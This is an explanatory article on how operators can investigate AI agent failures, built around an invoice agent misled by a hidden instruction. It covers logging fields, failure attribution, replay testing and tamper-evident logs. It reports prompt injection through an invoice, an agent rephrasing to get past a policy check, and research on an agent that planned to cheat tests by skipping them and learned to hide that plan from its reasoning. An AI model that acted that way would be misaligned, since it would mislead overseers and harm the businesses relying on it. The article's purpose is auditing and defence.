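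The framework is a way to generate hypotheses. The paper acknowledges that its list of causes is incomplete and that researchers still understand agent failures poorly. Its main example is an analysis of EchoLeak, done without the private records the paper calls for. Nobody has yet shown that an investigator with all this information would reach the right answer.

### The fields an operator needs

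For an operator, the recommendations come down to eight things to record.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Full context the model received | It shows whether an instruction or a misleading passage was there to act on. A summary may omit exactly that passage. |
| Model, prompt and harness versions | They show whether the agent that failed was the same one that worked the week before. |
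| Tool definitions | They show what the model could call and how each tool's description told it to behave. |
| Complete arguments and replies | They separate a wrong request by the model from a wrong action by the tool, and they preserve warnings. |
| Source of each retrieved passage | It separates the clerk's request from text that arrived inside an invoice, and points to the exact file version. |
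| Identity and delegated authority | They show which agent acted, for whom and within what limits. If the agent uses the clerk's login, the bank's records will show only the clerk. |
| Approvals | They show who approved what, when, and on the basis of which text. |
| Outcome | It shows what happened in the world. The invoice log ends with "queued", which is not the same as "paid". |

Some direct evidence supports the first of these. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) re-examined 184 failed runs from an existing collection whose logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it had received. In at least 21% of them, or about 39 runs, developers couldn't reliably tell from the outputs alone what had caused the failure. The project's own benchmark also records inputs, configurations and tool interactions. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which surveys this work, the full record improved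 the identification of causes by 76.5% in the best case.

No single company can record all eight fields. The operator can store only what the harness can capture, and then has to protect those records and set up alerts. If several agents pass work to one another, whoever runs the coordinating software has to link their records. Otherwise the wholesaler might have one log in which an agent asks for "the usual Halden payment" and another in which a different agent makes it, with nothing to connect the two. This is harder in systems that create an agent for one small task and delete it seconds later.

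The operator should also record the versions of the things it controls, such as standing instructions and supplier files. Clerks edit these, and an investigator in July needs the text that was in force on 3 June.

### Can the record answer the question?

An operator can't answer a question from a log that lacks the field the question depends on, however many other fields it has. Nian and colleagues therefore derive what the record must contain from the verdict an auditor has to give. The verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether the action complied with a policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence against alteration. For each part they define a property of the record, which they call a dimension of auditability.

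Action recoverability concerns whether the log records the actions that matter in enough detail to reconstruct them. It has two measures, because a log can do well on one and badly on the other. Coverage is the share of these actions that the log lists, and fidelity is the share of the required facts that it records about them. Suppose the wholesaler's policy requires five facts about each payment: the tool, the time, the amount, the account and the result. A metadata-only log would list every payment, so its coverage would be 100%, but it would record only the tool, the time and the result, so its fidelity would be 60%.

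Lifecycle coverage means that a log records the phases around an action, such as retries, refusals and approvals. In their example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log doesn't show that a policy check blocked an earlier attempt, or that a human gave approval after the agent rewrote it. Without those phases, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or got around the check by rephrasing.

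Policy checkability means that someone could use a mechanical test to decide from the record whether the agent followed a rule. The test can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Suppose the wholesaler requires a manager's approval for the first payment to any new account. If the log never records whether an account is new, nobody can use it to check that rule, whether it has six entries or 12,000.

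An operator can use the proposition to test its logs before any incident by writing out the rules it would want to check afterwards, underlining each fact they depend on, and looking for a matching field in the log. This takes an afternoon.

Responsibility attribution means recovering the chain from the user through the agents and tools to the final effect. Evidence integrity depends on what protects the record, which can range from nothing to signed entries. The five dimensions are also the basis for an "Auditability Card", a short disclosure that a product could publish, with one question for each dimension and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing.

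Nian and colleagues also address the objection that such records would slow an agent down. They describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The delay figure is a convincing estimate of the slowdown, but the attack result is weaker evidence because the set was small and Aegis came from the same research group. The group also hasn't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

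The method also covers only rules that software can check by looking at fields, such as "no payment to a new account without approval". It doesn't cover rules like "don't follow instructions hidden in documents". An operator could therefore have a log that meets all five conditions and learn from it that the payment broke a rule, but not why the model chose account 2208.

### Finding the step that went wrong

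Researchers call the search for that reason "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known test of it, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that require research. For each failure, an automated method has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step.

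A step t by agent i counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, let τ be the actual run, and let τ(i,t) be the same run with that one mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The step is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest is the answer. For the Halden payment, that would be the step where the model picked the wrong account, even if later comparing the account with the supplier file would also have prevented the loss.

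Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading and labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. The researchers then tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the decisive step: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the error. The short logs had at most ten steps, and the longest of the others had 130. In half the tests, the researchers also gave GPT-4o the correct answer to the original research question.

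| Exact step found (%) | Short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Longer logs, answer given | Longer logs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the right agent, which it did in 53.5% of cases, and going step by step was the best for finding the right step, which it did in 14.2%. The usual summary credits both figures to a single method. Random guessing finds the right step 11.6% of the time, averaged over the same four columns of results, so 14.2% is a very small improvement. On short logs, when the methods weren't given the correct answer, all three did worse than guessing.

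The wholesaler is in a somewhat better position because it knows which account the agent should have paid. It may also need only a rough location. On the longer logs, GPT-4o came within five steps of the right place 43% of the time when it read the whole log at once. But on logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models a different task, to find every error in a run and name its type. The benchmark has 148 runs of research and coding agents, recorded in the OpenTelemetry format that commercial products use. Four annotators marked 841 errors in them. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type right for 18% of the errors it reported in research runs and 5% in coding runs. Length was part of the problem, as coding runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three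 of the models couldn't process them at all.

An error in this sense need not cause anything. About 42% of the 841 errors were formatting mistakes or failures to follow an instruction, and many of those had little effect. A long list of such errors could slow an investigator down.

### Better scores since 2025

The results have improved considerably, mostly because researchers changed how the model reads the log. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each recorded operation in TRAIL separately, and added a few checks on the whole run. GPT-5.4 gave the correct location and type for 62% of the errors it reported in research runs and 64% of those in coding runs. When it read each run all at once, the figures were 15% and 1%.

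Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, produced these scores by testing its own method. They measure only how many of the reported errors were real, so a tool could score well while missing many others. The method's separate score for error types, which does penalise omissions, was the best in the comparison but reached only 0.55 for research runs and 0.70 for coding runs, where 1 is perfect.

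Finding the decisive step remains harder. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method on Who&When with three newer models and got the exact step in 22–27% of cases, and a step within three of it in about 60%. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested seven models on a wider set of tasks, counting an answer as correct if it named the true step or any of the three before it. Their averages ranged from 40% to 44%. The models reached 54–74% on the short Who&When logs, where four steps are a large part of the run, but only 13–26% on runs from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no steady improvement with model size or capability.

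Some of the published scores may also reflect how the researchers labelled the data. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied failures of a customer-service agent that works on an airline or shop database. They could reset the database and test whether the correct actions would still reach the goal after each change the agent made. Some step had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the agent had stopped too early, and the label was placed by convention at the point where it gave up, which is close to the end. A rule that always chooses the last step was right 67–96% of the time on their data, but it did about as well as chance on the 66 failures with a confirmed step. Several published methods still beat such rules on other benchmarks, so the criticism doesn't invalidate the whole field,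 but an accuracy figure means little without a simple rule's score for comparison.

Their result also affects what an investigator should expect to find. In the Halden payment, the money went to the wrong place at a particular step. If the agent had never paid Halden, there might be no such step, and it would be more useful to ask what should have prompted the agent to continue.

People can read the same complete log and still disagree about the cause of a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several annotators' answers instead of forcing a consensus, because annotators may reasonably differ about how the agent should have approached the task. If an agent misreads an invoice, one reader might blame the misreading, while another blames the lack of a check against the supplier file.

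Researchers can also get more certain labels by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. To build it, researchers inserted one known error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs in which the error caused a failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make in normal work.

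For now, an operator can reasonably use a model to shortlist passages in a long log and have a person check them against the original documents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the earliest failure for which the log has evidence, and warns that a complete log can otherwise become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". With the wrong explanation, the wholesaler might retrain the clerk while the hidden instruction keeps working in the next invoice.

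### Why the model's own explanation isn't enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which may help an investigator find the cause of an action faster. If the model wrote "the invoice asks for payment to 2208", the investigator knows to check the invoice. Such text has been useful in practice. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which an agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code.

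The same study found that a model penalised during training for reasoning about cheating could learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still misbehave. Ezell and colleagues also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what led to its answer. The model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates its final reply, and that text may leave out some of what influences the next action. A model that acted on the hidden instruction might write only "paying the account given on the invoice".

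Naagarajan and Streif (2026) provide some evidence that a transcript can lack information that exists inside the model. They compared two methods of telling failed runs from successful ones, neither of which was shown any examples of failure. One measured how unusual the agent's text was, and the other measured how unusual its activations were (the numbers inside the model as it was about to act). They scored each method by how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activation method scored 0.79 and the text method scored 0.55. A language model that read the runs and judged whether they had succeeded scored 0.43.

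The gap changed in a smaller set of runs in which a different model played the customer: the text scored 0.81 and the activations 0.78. The experiment tested failure detection across everything the agent wrote, so it doesn't show that any particular explanation was false. The wholesaler couldn't use the method on its own, because the activations exist only on the model developer's machines.

Written reasoning is therefore worth keeping as a source of leads. If it mentions an instruction in the invoice, the investigator can search the invoice for it. A hidden instruction is still a possible explanation when the reasoning doesn't mention one, so the investigator then has to look at the full input.

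### Running the agent again

An engineer who wants to know why a program crashed usually starts by making it crash again. This may not work for an agent that made a wrong payment, because the same request may produce a correct one the second time. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs can diverge after a few words and call different tools. Since the first run, the developer may also have replaced the model, the agent's memory may have gained new notes, a clerk may have corrected the supplier file, or the data returned by the payment tool may have changed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats such randomness and hidden state as a problem to settle before any analysis of causes. It checks which reconstructed situations match the original closely enough to be usable, but doesn't take a match as proof that an explanation is right.

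Reproducing a rare fault can take many reruns. If the agent pays the wrong account in 10% of runs from exactly the same starting point, there is a 35% chance that ten reruns will all go well. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, and about 1,500 if it occurs once in 500 runs. All of these runs need a test version of the bank's service so that the wholesaler doesn't repeatedly send Halden real money.

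Reruns are more useful for comparing explanations than for reproducing the fault. The wholesaler could run the agent 20 times on the original invoice and 20 times on a copy without the hidden text. If the agent pays 2208 in 18 of the original runs and none of the others, the hidden text is almost certainly the cause. If it pays 2208 in only two of the original runs and none of the others, the result is weak evidence against the hidden text, because a fault that occurs in 10% of runs would be absent from a set of 20 about 12% of the time by chance.

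This comparison needs the unchanged runs. Without them, an investigator might fix the prompt, see a correct payment and credit the fix for a result that was due to chance. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* describes a method called ReplayRCA that works on the same principle. It restores the situation and compares a changed action with a "placebo", in which the original action runs again.

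The version fields and the full context are useful here. If the log contains the exact input, the investigator can start from the same text even if the model has changed slightly. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to give investigators secure access to the original model version after severe incidents. An operator using a hosted model can't arrange that alone and might ask the provider about it before signing the contract.

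### Personal data, trade secrets and how long to keep a log

A full log is dangerous in itself because it puts sensitive information in one place, where anyone who broke in would find it. It would contain suppliers' bank details, clerks' names and whatever else was in the documents the agent read, and it might include the model developer's system prompt or a customer's confidential prices. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the principle of data minimisation in European privacy law, under which an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They list redaction, encryption and selective recording as possible remedies, but haven't established which would leave a record good enough for an audit.

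The objection is a better reason to restrict who can read the log than to leave the content out of it. The wholesaler could let its support staff see only metadata, and require two people to open a run's content together and record why. Incident reports to outsiders can contain redacted extracts, as Ezell and colleagues propose. They also suggest that developers protect trade secrets by letting investigators work on site or through a special interface, so that the system never leaves the company.

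Minimisation works best on fields whose role is known in advance. For an account number, the log could store a fingerprint made with a secret key. Anyone with the key could then check whether the invoice, the tool call and the bank's record all referred to the same account, without the full number appearing in the log. The key is needed because a computer could try every possible account number against an ordinary hash. Minimisation is much less suited to the text of an invoice. An automatic filter that removes free text as a privacy risk would also remove the hidden instruction, so the wholesaler would need to keep the original and restrict access to it more tightly.

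Deciding how long to keep logs raises a similar conflict, because each extra month increases both the risk of a leak and the chance that a log still exists when someone needs it. Storage cost matters little for a business like the wholesaler. If each run takes up 100 kilobytes, 200 runs a day need about 7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick.

Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period for keeping logs, which the company can extend when an investigation requires it, and longer storage where an incident is more likely or would do more harm. They give financial decisions and purchases as examples, so the invoice agent qualifies for longer storage. They don't say how long the period should be, but it makes sense to base it on how long mistakes take to discover. If the wholesaler checks its accounts every quarter and the check takes four weeks, a mistake from the first day of the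 quarter may surface after about 120 days. If logs were kept for only 30 days, the entries for most of the mistakes found in the quarterly check would already be gone.

An operator can also keep different log fields for different periods. The wholesaler might keep full inputs for 120 days, and then only the arguments, replies, approvals and versions until its yearly audit is over. After the 120 days, it could still establish what the agent paid and who approved it, but probably not whether an invoice contained a hidden instruction. Any minimum period set by law takes precedence.

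How long the model developer keeps its copy varies by product and changes over time, so an operator should check its current contract. If the developer has agreed to store nothing, the operator's log may be the only full record of what the model received.

Whatever the retention periods are, someone has to be able to stop the logs from being deleted. Halden's complaint arrives about six weeks after the agent handled the invoice. With a 120-day limit, the wholesaler then has about 11 weeks before its software deletes the run's log, and an investigation involving a bank, a tool supplier and a model developer can easily take longer than that.

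## How do tamper-evident logs work?

Suppose the wholesaler stops the deletion in time and shows Halden the complete log of the run. Halden may still doubt the log, because the wholesaler might owe Halden €4,180 and has had six weeks to edit it. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect such edits but can't prevent them. Cryptographers developed the main techniques between about 1991 and 2009, and recent designs for agent logs mostly combine them. Each technique addresses a weakness in simpler methods.

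### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, each entry carries a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it. If rᵢ is the text of entry i and H is a hash function, the fingerprint is

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Since h₁ goes into h₂ and h₂ goes into h₃, the last fingerprint depends on every entry in the log.

Four entries from the Halden run record that the agent read the invoice, saved €4,180 in the ledger, got the clerk's approval and queued the payment. The log stores a fingerprint for each entry, h₁ to h₄. To check an entry, an auditor computes H from its text and the previous entry's stored fingerprint, then compares the result with the entry's own stored fingerprint. Now suppose someone changes the amount in entry 2 to €4,810.

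| What the editor replaces | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the amount | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| the amount and h₂ | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| the amount, h₂ and h₃ | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| the amount, h₂, h₃ and h₄ | passes | passes | passes | passes |

If an editor corrects only one fingerprint, the check fails at the next entry instead, but correcting every later fingerprint as well removes the failure. Anyone who controls the whole log can do this, because the hash function is public and needs no secret, and a computer can recompute a million fingerprints in seconds. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the editor deletes entry 4 and h₄, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain.

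Fingerprints also depend on the exact characters in a record. "4180.0" and "4180.00" are the same amount but have different hashes, and so do two records with the same fields in a different order. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a proposal for agent records, warns that two systems may hash different bytes while treating them as the same event. A copy with the same content would then look altered, so log formats specify exactly how each record must be written.

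### Keys that change after every entry

A log is harder to forge if the harness signs each fingerprint with a secret key, because someone without the key can't make valid replacements. This protects the log from the company that stores it, for example. But an intruder who takes over the machine that runs the harness can use the key stored there to sign a new history.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved part of this problem with a key that changes after every entry. (They published the journal version of the paper in 1999.) Their scheme uses a message authentication code, or MAC, a fingerprint that only someone with the right key can compute or check. In slightly simplified form, it works like this:

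1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key, A₁, with a trusted machine somewhere else.
2. For entry i, the logging machine computes the chain fingerprint hᵢ and stores it with a tag, MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ).
3. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.

An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds only key 1,001. The intruder can compute every later key from it, but can't run the hash function backwards to get key 1,000. A changed version of entry 400 would need a tag made with key 400, which no longer exists on the compromised machine. The trusted machine kept A₁, so it can compute all the keys and check every tag. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) developed the same kind of protection, which is now usually called "forward security".

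Schneier and Kelsey describe some limits of the scheme. After a break-in, the intruder controls what the machine writes. The entry in progress is also at risk if the intruder arrives before the machine has erased that entry's key. The scheme is unnecessary if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each entry there.

Another weakness is that anyone who can check the tags can also forge them, because checking a tag requires the same secret key as creating one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key signatures instead, so an auditor can verify a log without being able to forge one.

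Deletion is harder to deal with. According to Schneier and Kelsey, no cryptographic method can prevent it, so an operator would need something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They expected the trusted machine to detect missing entries the next time the two machines communicated. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, pointed out that this fails for the end of the log. An intruder can remove the last 50 entries, which are the most likely to contain traces of the break-in, and the trusted machine won't detect the loss unless it has a record of how long the log should be. Their scheme combines all the tags into one running signature and erases the separate ones. To shorten the log undetected, the intruder would need an earlier version of the running signature, which the machine has already overwritten.

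Ma and Tsudik also found that an auditor who checks only the newest tag can miss a change to an old entry. The newest fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries, but an intruder who has stolen the current key can change an old entry, recompute the chain and put a valid tag on the newest fingerprint. The auditor will find the change only by checking the older tags as well.

All of these schemes assume an honest owner and a dishonest intruder, but in the dispute with Halden the suspect is the wholesaler, which owns the log. Its machine held A₁ at the start, so the wholesaler could have saved a copy and used it to rewrite the whole log with a valid tag on every entry.

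### Checkpoints and timestamps

The remedy is to give checkpoints early to a party that doesn't control the log. A checkpoint is a fingerprint of the log at one moment. Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes 1,200 entries a day, and at six every evening the wholesaler emails its auditor the number of entries so far and the latest fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint is 32 bytes long and contains no readable information about any invoice.

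In July, the auditor recomputes the chain and compares it with the email from 3 June. If anyone has since changed, removed or inserted an entry from before that evening, the fingerprints differ. The auditor can also detect entries cut from the end, because the auditor knows how many there were. The wholesaler can still rewrite any entry it wrote after the latest checkpoint. The entry for the Halden payment at 09:14 could be changed for almost nine hours, so an operator that handles payments might want a checkpoint every few minutes.

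Schneier and Kelsey suggest having machines regularly record each other's latest fingerprints in their own logs. If the wholesaler and the bank did this, the wholesaler couldn't rewrite its June entries without contradicting the bank's log.

A checkpoint is only as good as its date, and the auditor might be willing to backdate one. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, addressed this problem. They began with a service that stores a copy of each document and notes when it arrived, like a safe-deposit box. This is expensive, and the service gets to read everything. They improved it in three steps:

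1. The client sends only the document's hash, so the service never sees the content.
2. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The client can show it to anyone, and the service doesn't need to keep records.
3. The service includes data from the previous request in each certificate, and tells the client who made the next request.

The third step makes it hard for a dishonest service to backdate a fingerprint. To date one to 3 June, the service would have to insert a new certificate between two that other clients already hold, but the later of those contains data from the earlier one rather than the new one. Its remaining option is to invent a whole sequence of clients, long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking before reaching the end.

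Publishing a log's hashes makes it impractical to change them later without detection. A company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and prints its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). To hide a change to an old hash, someone would have to alter the copies of the newspaper in homes and libraries.

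A timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain time, but the text could be much older. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat it, in most cases, only as evidence that nobody has backdated the document. Brömme makes a similar distinction for agents. A timestamp from 18:00 shows that the entry about the payment existed by then, but not that the payment took place at 09:14.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are awkward to check when a log is long, because an auditor has to follow the chain from an entry to a checkpoint to confirm that the entry belongs to it. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million entries, while their own method needed 3 kilobytes.

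They used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries it looks like this:

```
                     Root
              /                \
         N1234                  N5678
        /     \                /     \
     N12       N34          N56       N78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4      L5   L6   L7   L8
```

L1 to L8 are the hashes of the eight entries. Each value above them is the hash of the two values below it, so N34 = H(L3, L4), and the root depends on all eight entries. The checkpoint consists of the root and the number of entries.

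Suppose entry 3 is the Halden payment and the wholesaler wants to show that it was in the log. It gives Halden the text of entry 3 and three hashes, L4, N12 and N5678. Halden then computes

- L3 from the text of the entry
- N34 = H(L3, L4)
- N1234 = H(N12, N34)
- Root = H(N1234, N5678)

and compares the root with the checkpoint. Halden never sees the other seven entries, which may concern its competitors. If the wholesaler had changed the text of entry 3, it would need different values for the three hashes that still led to the same root, and nobody can feasibly find such values.

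The tree also lets the wholesaler show, with only a few hashes, that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor has a checkpoint from when the log had six entries and the root was H(N1234, N56). (Designs differ in how they treat a tree that isn't full.) The wholesaler now supplies N1234, N56 and N78. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two, then uses all three to compute H(N1234, H(N56, N78)), which should equal the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same in both logs, and the auditor didn't have to read any of them.

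A proof contains about one hash for each level of the tree. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the number of entries adds one more hash to the proof.

The best-known use of this method is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) notes that the system uses the trees Crosby and Wallach described. The owner of a web address can search the logs for certificates that somebody else obtained for that address.

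The proofs only help if people ask for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that if a logger knows nobody will ever check a certain entry, it can change that entry undetected, so the log isn't tamper-evident. The wholesaler's auditor should therefore request proofs regularly, at times the wholesaler can't predict, rather than wait for a complaint.

### Different logs for different auditors

An operator can also keep two logs. Suppose the wholesaler's agent told the bank to pay account 2208. The wholesaler tells Halden that the agent specified account 7731 and the bank made a mistake, and shows Halden's auditor a log that matches this claim. It shows the bank the real log, because the bank already knows which account number it received.

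Both logs have complete chains and valid signatures. The wholesaler has sent each auditor regular checkpoints from that auditor's version, so every proof checks out. Checking more carefully wouldn't help either auditor, since neither log contains an error.

The auditors can expose this by comparing checkpoints. A single append-only log has only one root at each length. If both auditors hold a checkpoint for 1,200 entries and the roots differ, the wholesaler has kept two versions, and its signatures on both make that hard to deny. If the checkpoints are from different times, the auditors can ask for proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the wholesaler won't be able to give.

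In Crosby and Wallach's design, either everyone who receives a checkpoint immediately passes it on to several auditors, or the logger publishes its checkpoints where all auditors see the same ones. The design relies on at least one auditor being honest. If checkpoints weren't shared in some such way, Halden and the bank could each verify the log every day for years and never discover that they were seeing different versions.

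### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) combines these methods in a logger for AI agents and tests what each adds. The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events. It hashes each tree's root together with the hash from the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It then writes the new hash to a public blockchain as a checkpoint.

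For the main test, a program generated a log of 10,000 events from an imaginary agent. The researchers edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end. They also created second versions of the log that branched off at ten points. The table shows the share of cases in which the verifier detected the tampering.

| Kind of tampering | No hashes | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and outside checkpoints |
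|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed one edit and one deletion, both of the last event. In this design, each event stores the hash of the previous one, so no hash in the chain covers the last event. The Merkle tree does cover it, because the tree contains a separate hash of every event. The verifier raised no false alarms.

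These rates overstate the protection in the two middle columns. The 90% and 100% apply only to someone who changes the log and leaves the hashes alone. An editor who recomputed all the later hashes, like the one in the four-entry example, would escape detection by the chain wherever the change was made. The same editor could also rebuild the Merkle trees if their roots were still on the same machine. Only the outside checkpoints help against a determined owner.

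The results also follow almost entirely from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The tampering test was a single run on artificial data, and the researchers didn't compare their blockchain with any other place to store checkpoints.

The overhead figures are more informative. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a checkpoint, which it could do in the background. The slowdown was similarly small when the researchers replayed five runs of a real coding agent, though these contained only 38 events. As with Aegis, the delay is much shorter than a model's response time.

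### Where should the checkpoints go?

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places for checkpoints:

| Place | What a checker has to trust | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprints sent to others | the signing key | whose key counts | negligible |
| Timestamp service | the service | which service | low |
| Transparency log | the log's operator | which log | low |
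| Public blockchain | that the chain keeps running | nothing, according to the paper | medium |

A transparency log is a public, append-only list built on a Merkle tree, as in Certificate Transparency. A public blockchain is a list that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it.

The blockchain's advantage is that it can settle a dispute between strangers. If the wholesaler and Halden never agreed on a timestamp service, either could reject the other's choice afterwards. But "nothing" in the third column overstates this advantage, because someone checking a log needs to know which blockchain account belongs to the wholesaler's recorder. If the wholesaler had two accounts, it could post a different version of its log from each and tell Halden about only one. To prevent this, each operator in the paper's design announces its account separately, for example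 in a signed statement, so the parties still need to agree on a source for that announcement.

The places also differ in how well they expose a second version of a log. An ordinary timestamp service doesn't have to keep any record of what it signed, and it would issue genuine stamps for the checkpoints of both versions. A transparency log or blockchain makes both checkpoints public, so someone can find them. But the operator of a transparency log could show different lists to different people, so other parties have to monitor the log and compare what they see.

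Cost depends mainly on which blockchain the operator uses. With a checkpoint every 100 events, recording 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a network that runs on top of it. These estimates combine measured usage with assumed fees, and fees change a lot. At the lower price, the wholesaler would pay about $10 a year to record its 1,200 entries a day, with a checkpoint roughly every 40 minutes of an eight-hour day.

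A blockchain may also be slow or temporarily unavailable, and the log has no outside protection while it waits. An operator could delay a checkpoint on purpose to keep a batch open for editing, so someone needs to monitor whether checkpoints arrive on time. The order of checkpoints on the chain isn't evidence of the order of events, because, as Brömme notes, it can depend on fees and network delays. Brömme recommends numbering the events before they leave the operator.

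Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Where two companies already share an auditor, they think a timestamp service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. Most of the wholesaler's relationships are of this kind, and a daily timestamp with copies to the auditor and the bank would probably serve it well. A public blockchain makes more sense when agents from companies that have never dealt with each other make agreements.

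### A draft standard for agent logs

If every product builds its chain differently, an auditor needs different software for each one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

Each record in the format identifies the agent and its software version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. It also contains the SHA-256 hash of the complete previous record. Signatures are optional. At the end of a session, the agent writes a closing record with the number of records and a hash that covers the whole session. The draft recommends storing this hash in a separate append-only system. For agents with stronger identity checks, it also recommends that a separate component write the records and, at the higher levels,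 that an outside service timestamp them.

The August version added a rule that any system that counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act must write a record before any action that moves money and another afterwards. For the Halden payment, the first record would show that the approval came before the payment, which a single record written afterwards can't do.

In the draft, every session starts a new chain, so someone could delete a whole session without breaking a link in any other. The closing record is only recommended, and the draft treats a session without one as a crash, so someone could cut off the end of a session and make it look like a technical failure. Storing the session hashes elsewhere would expose both kinds of tampering if the session had closed normally and its hash had left the operator's control beforehand.

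The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and allows only their hashes. To be able to search an invoice for hidden instructions, an operator therefore has to keep the originals in a separate system, which the draft permits.

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, published the first version in March 2026 as an individual draft, meaning that no IETF working group backed it. The August version is still an individual draft and expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The "Standards Track" label in its header reflects Sharif's aim, not a decision by the IETF. The IETF has no standard for agent logs yet, so following the draft doesn't make a product compliant with one.

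### Erasing contents while keeping the hashes

European privacy law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. If one of the wholesaler's suppliers is a self-employed designer, her invoices contain her name and bank details. Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one, so a deletion required by law looks the same as tampering.

The usual solution is to keep the contents out of the chain. The Flight Recorder builds its chain and trees from short event records, each with a hash of the full contents, and stores the encrypted contents elsewhere. The operator can delete the contents but keep the hash, and every later check will pass.

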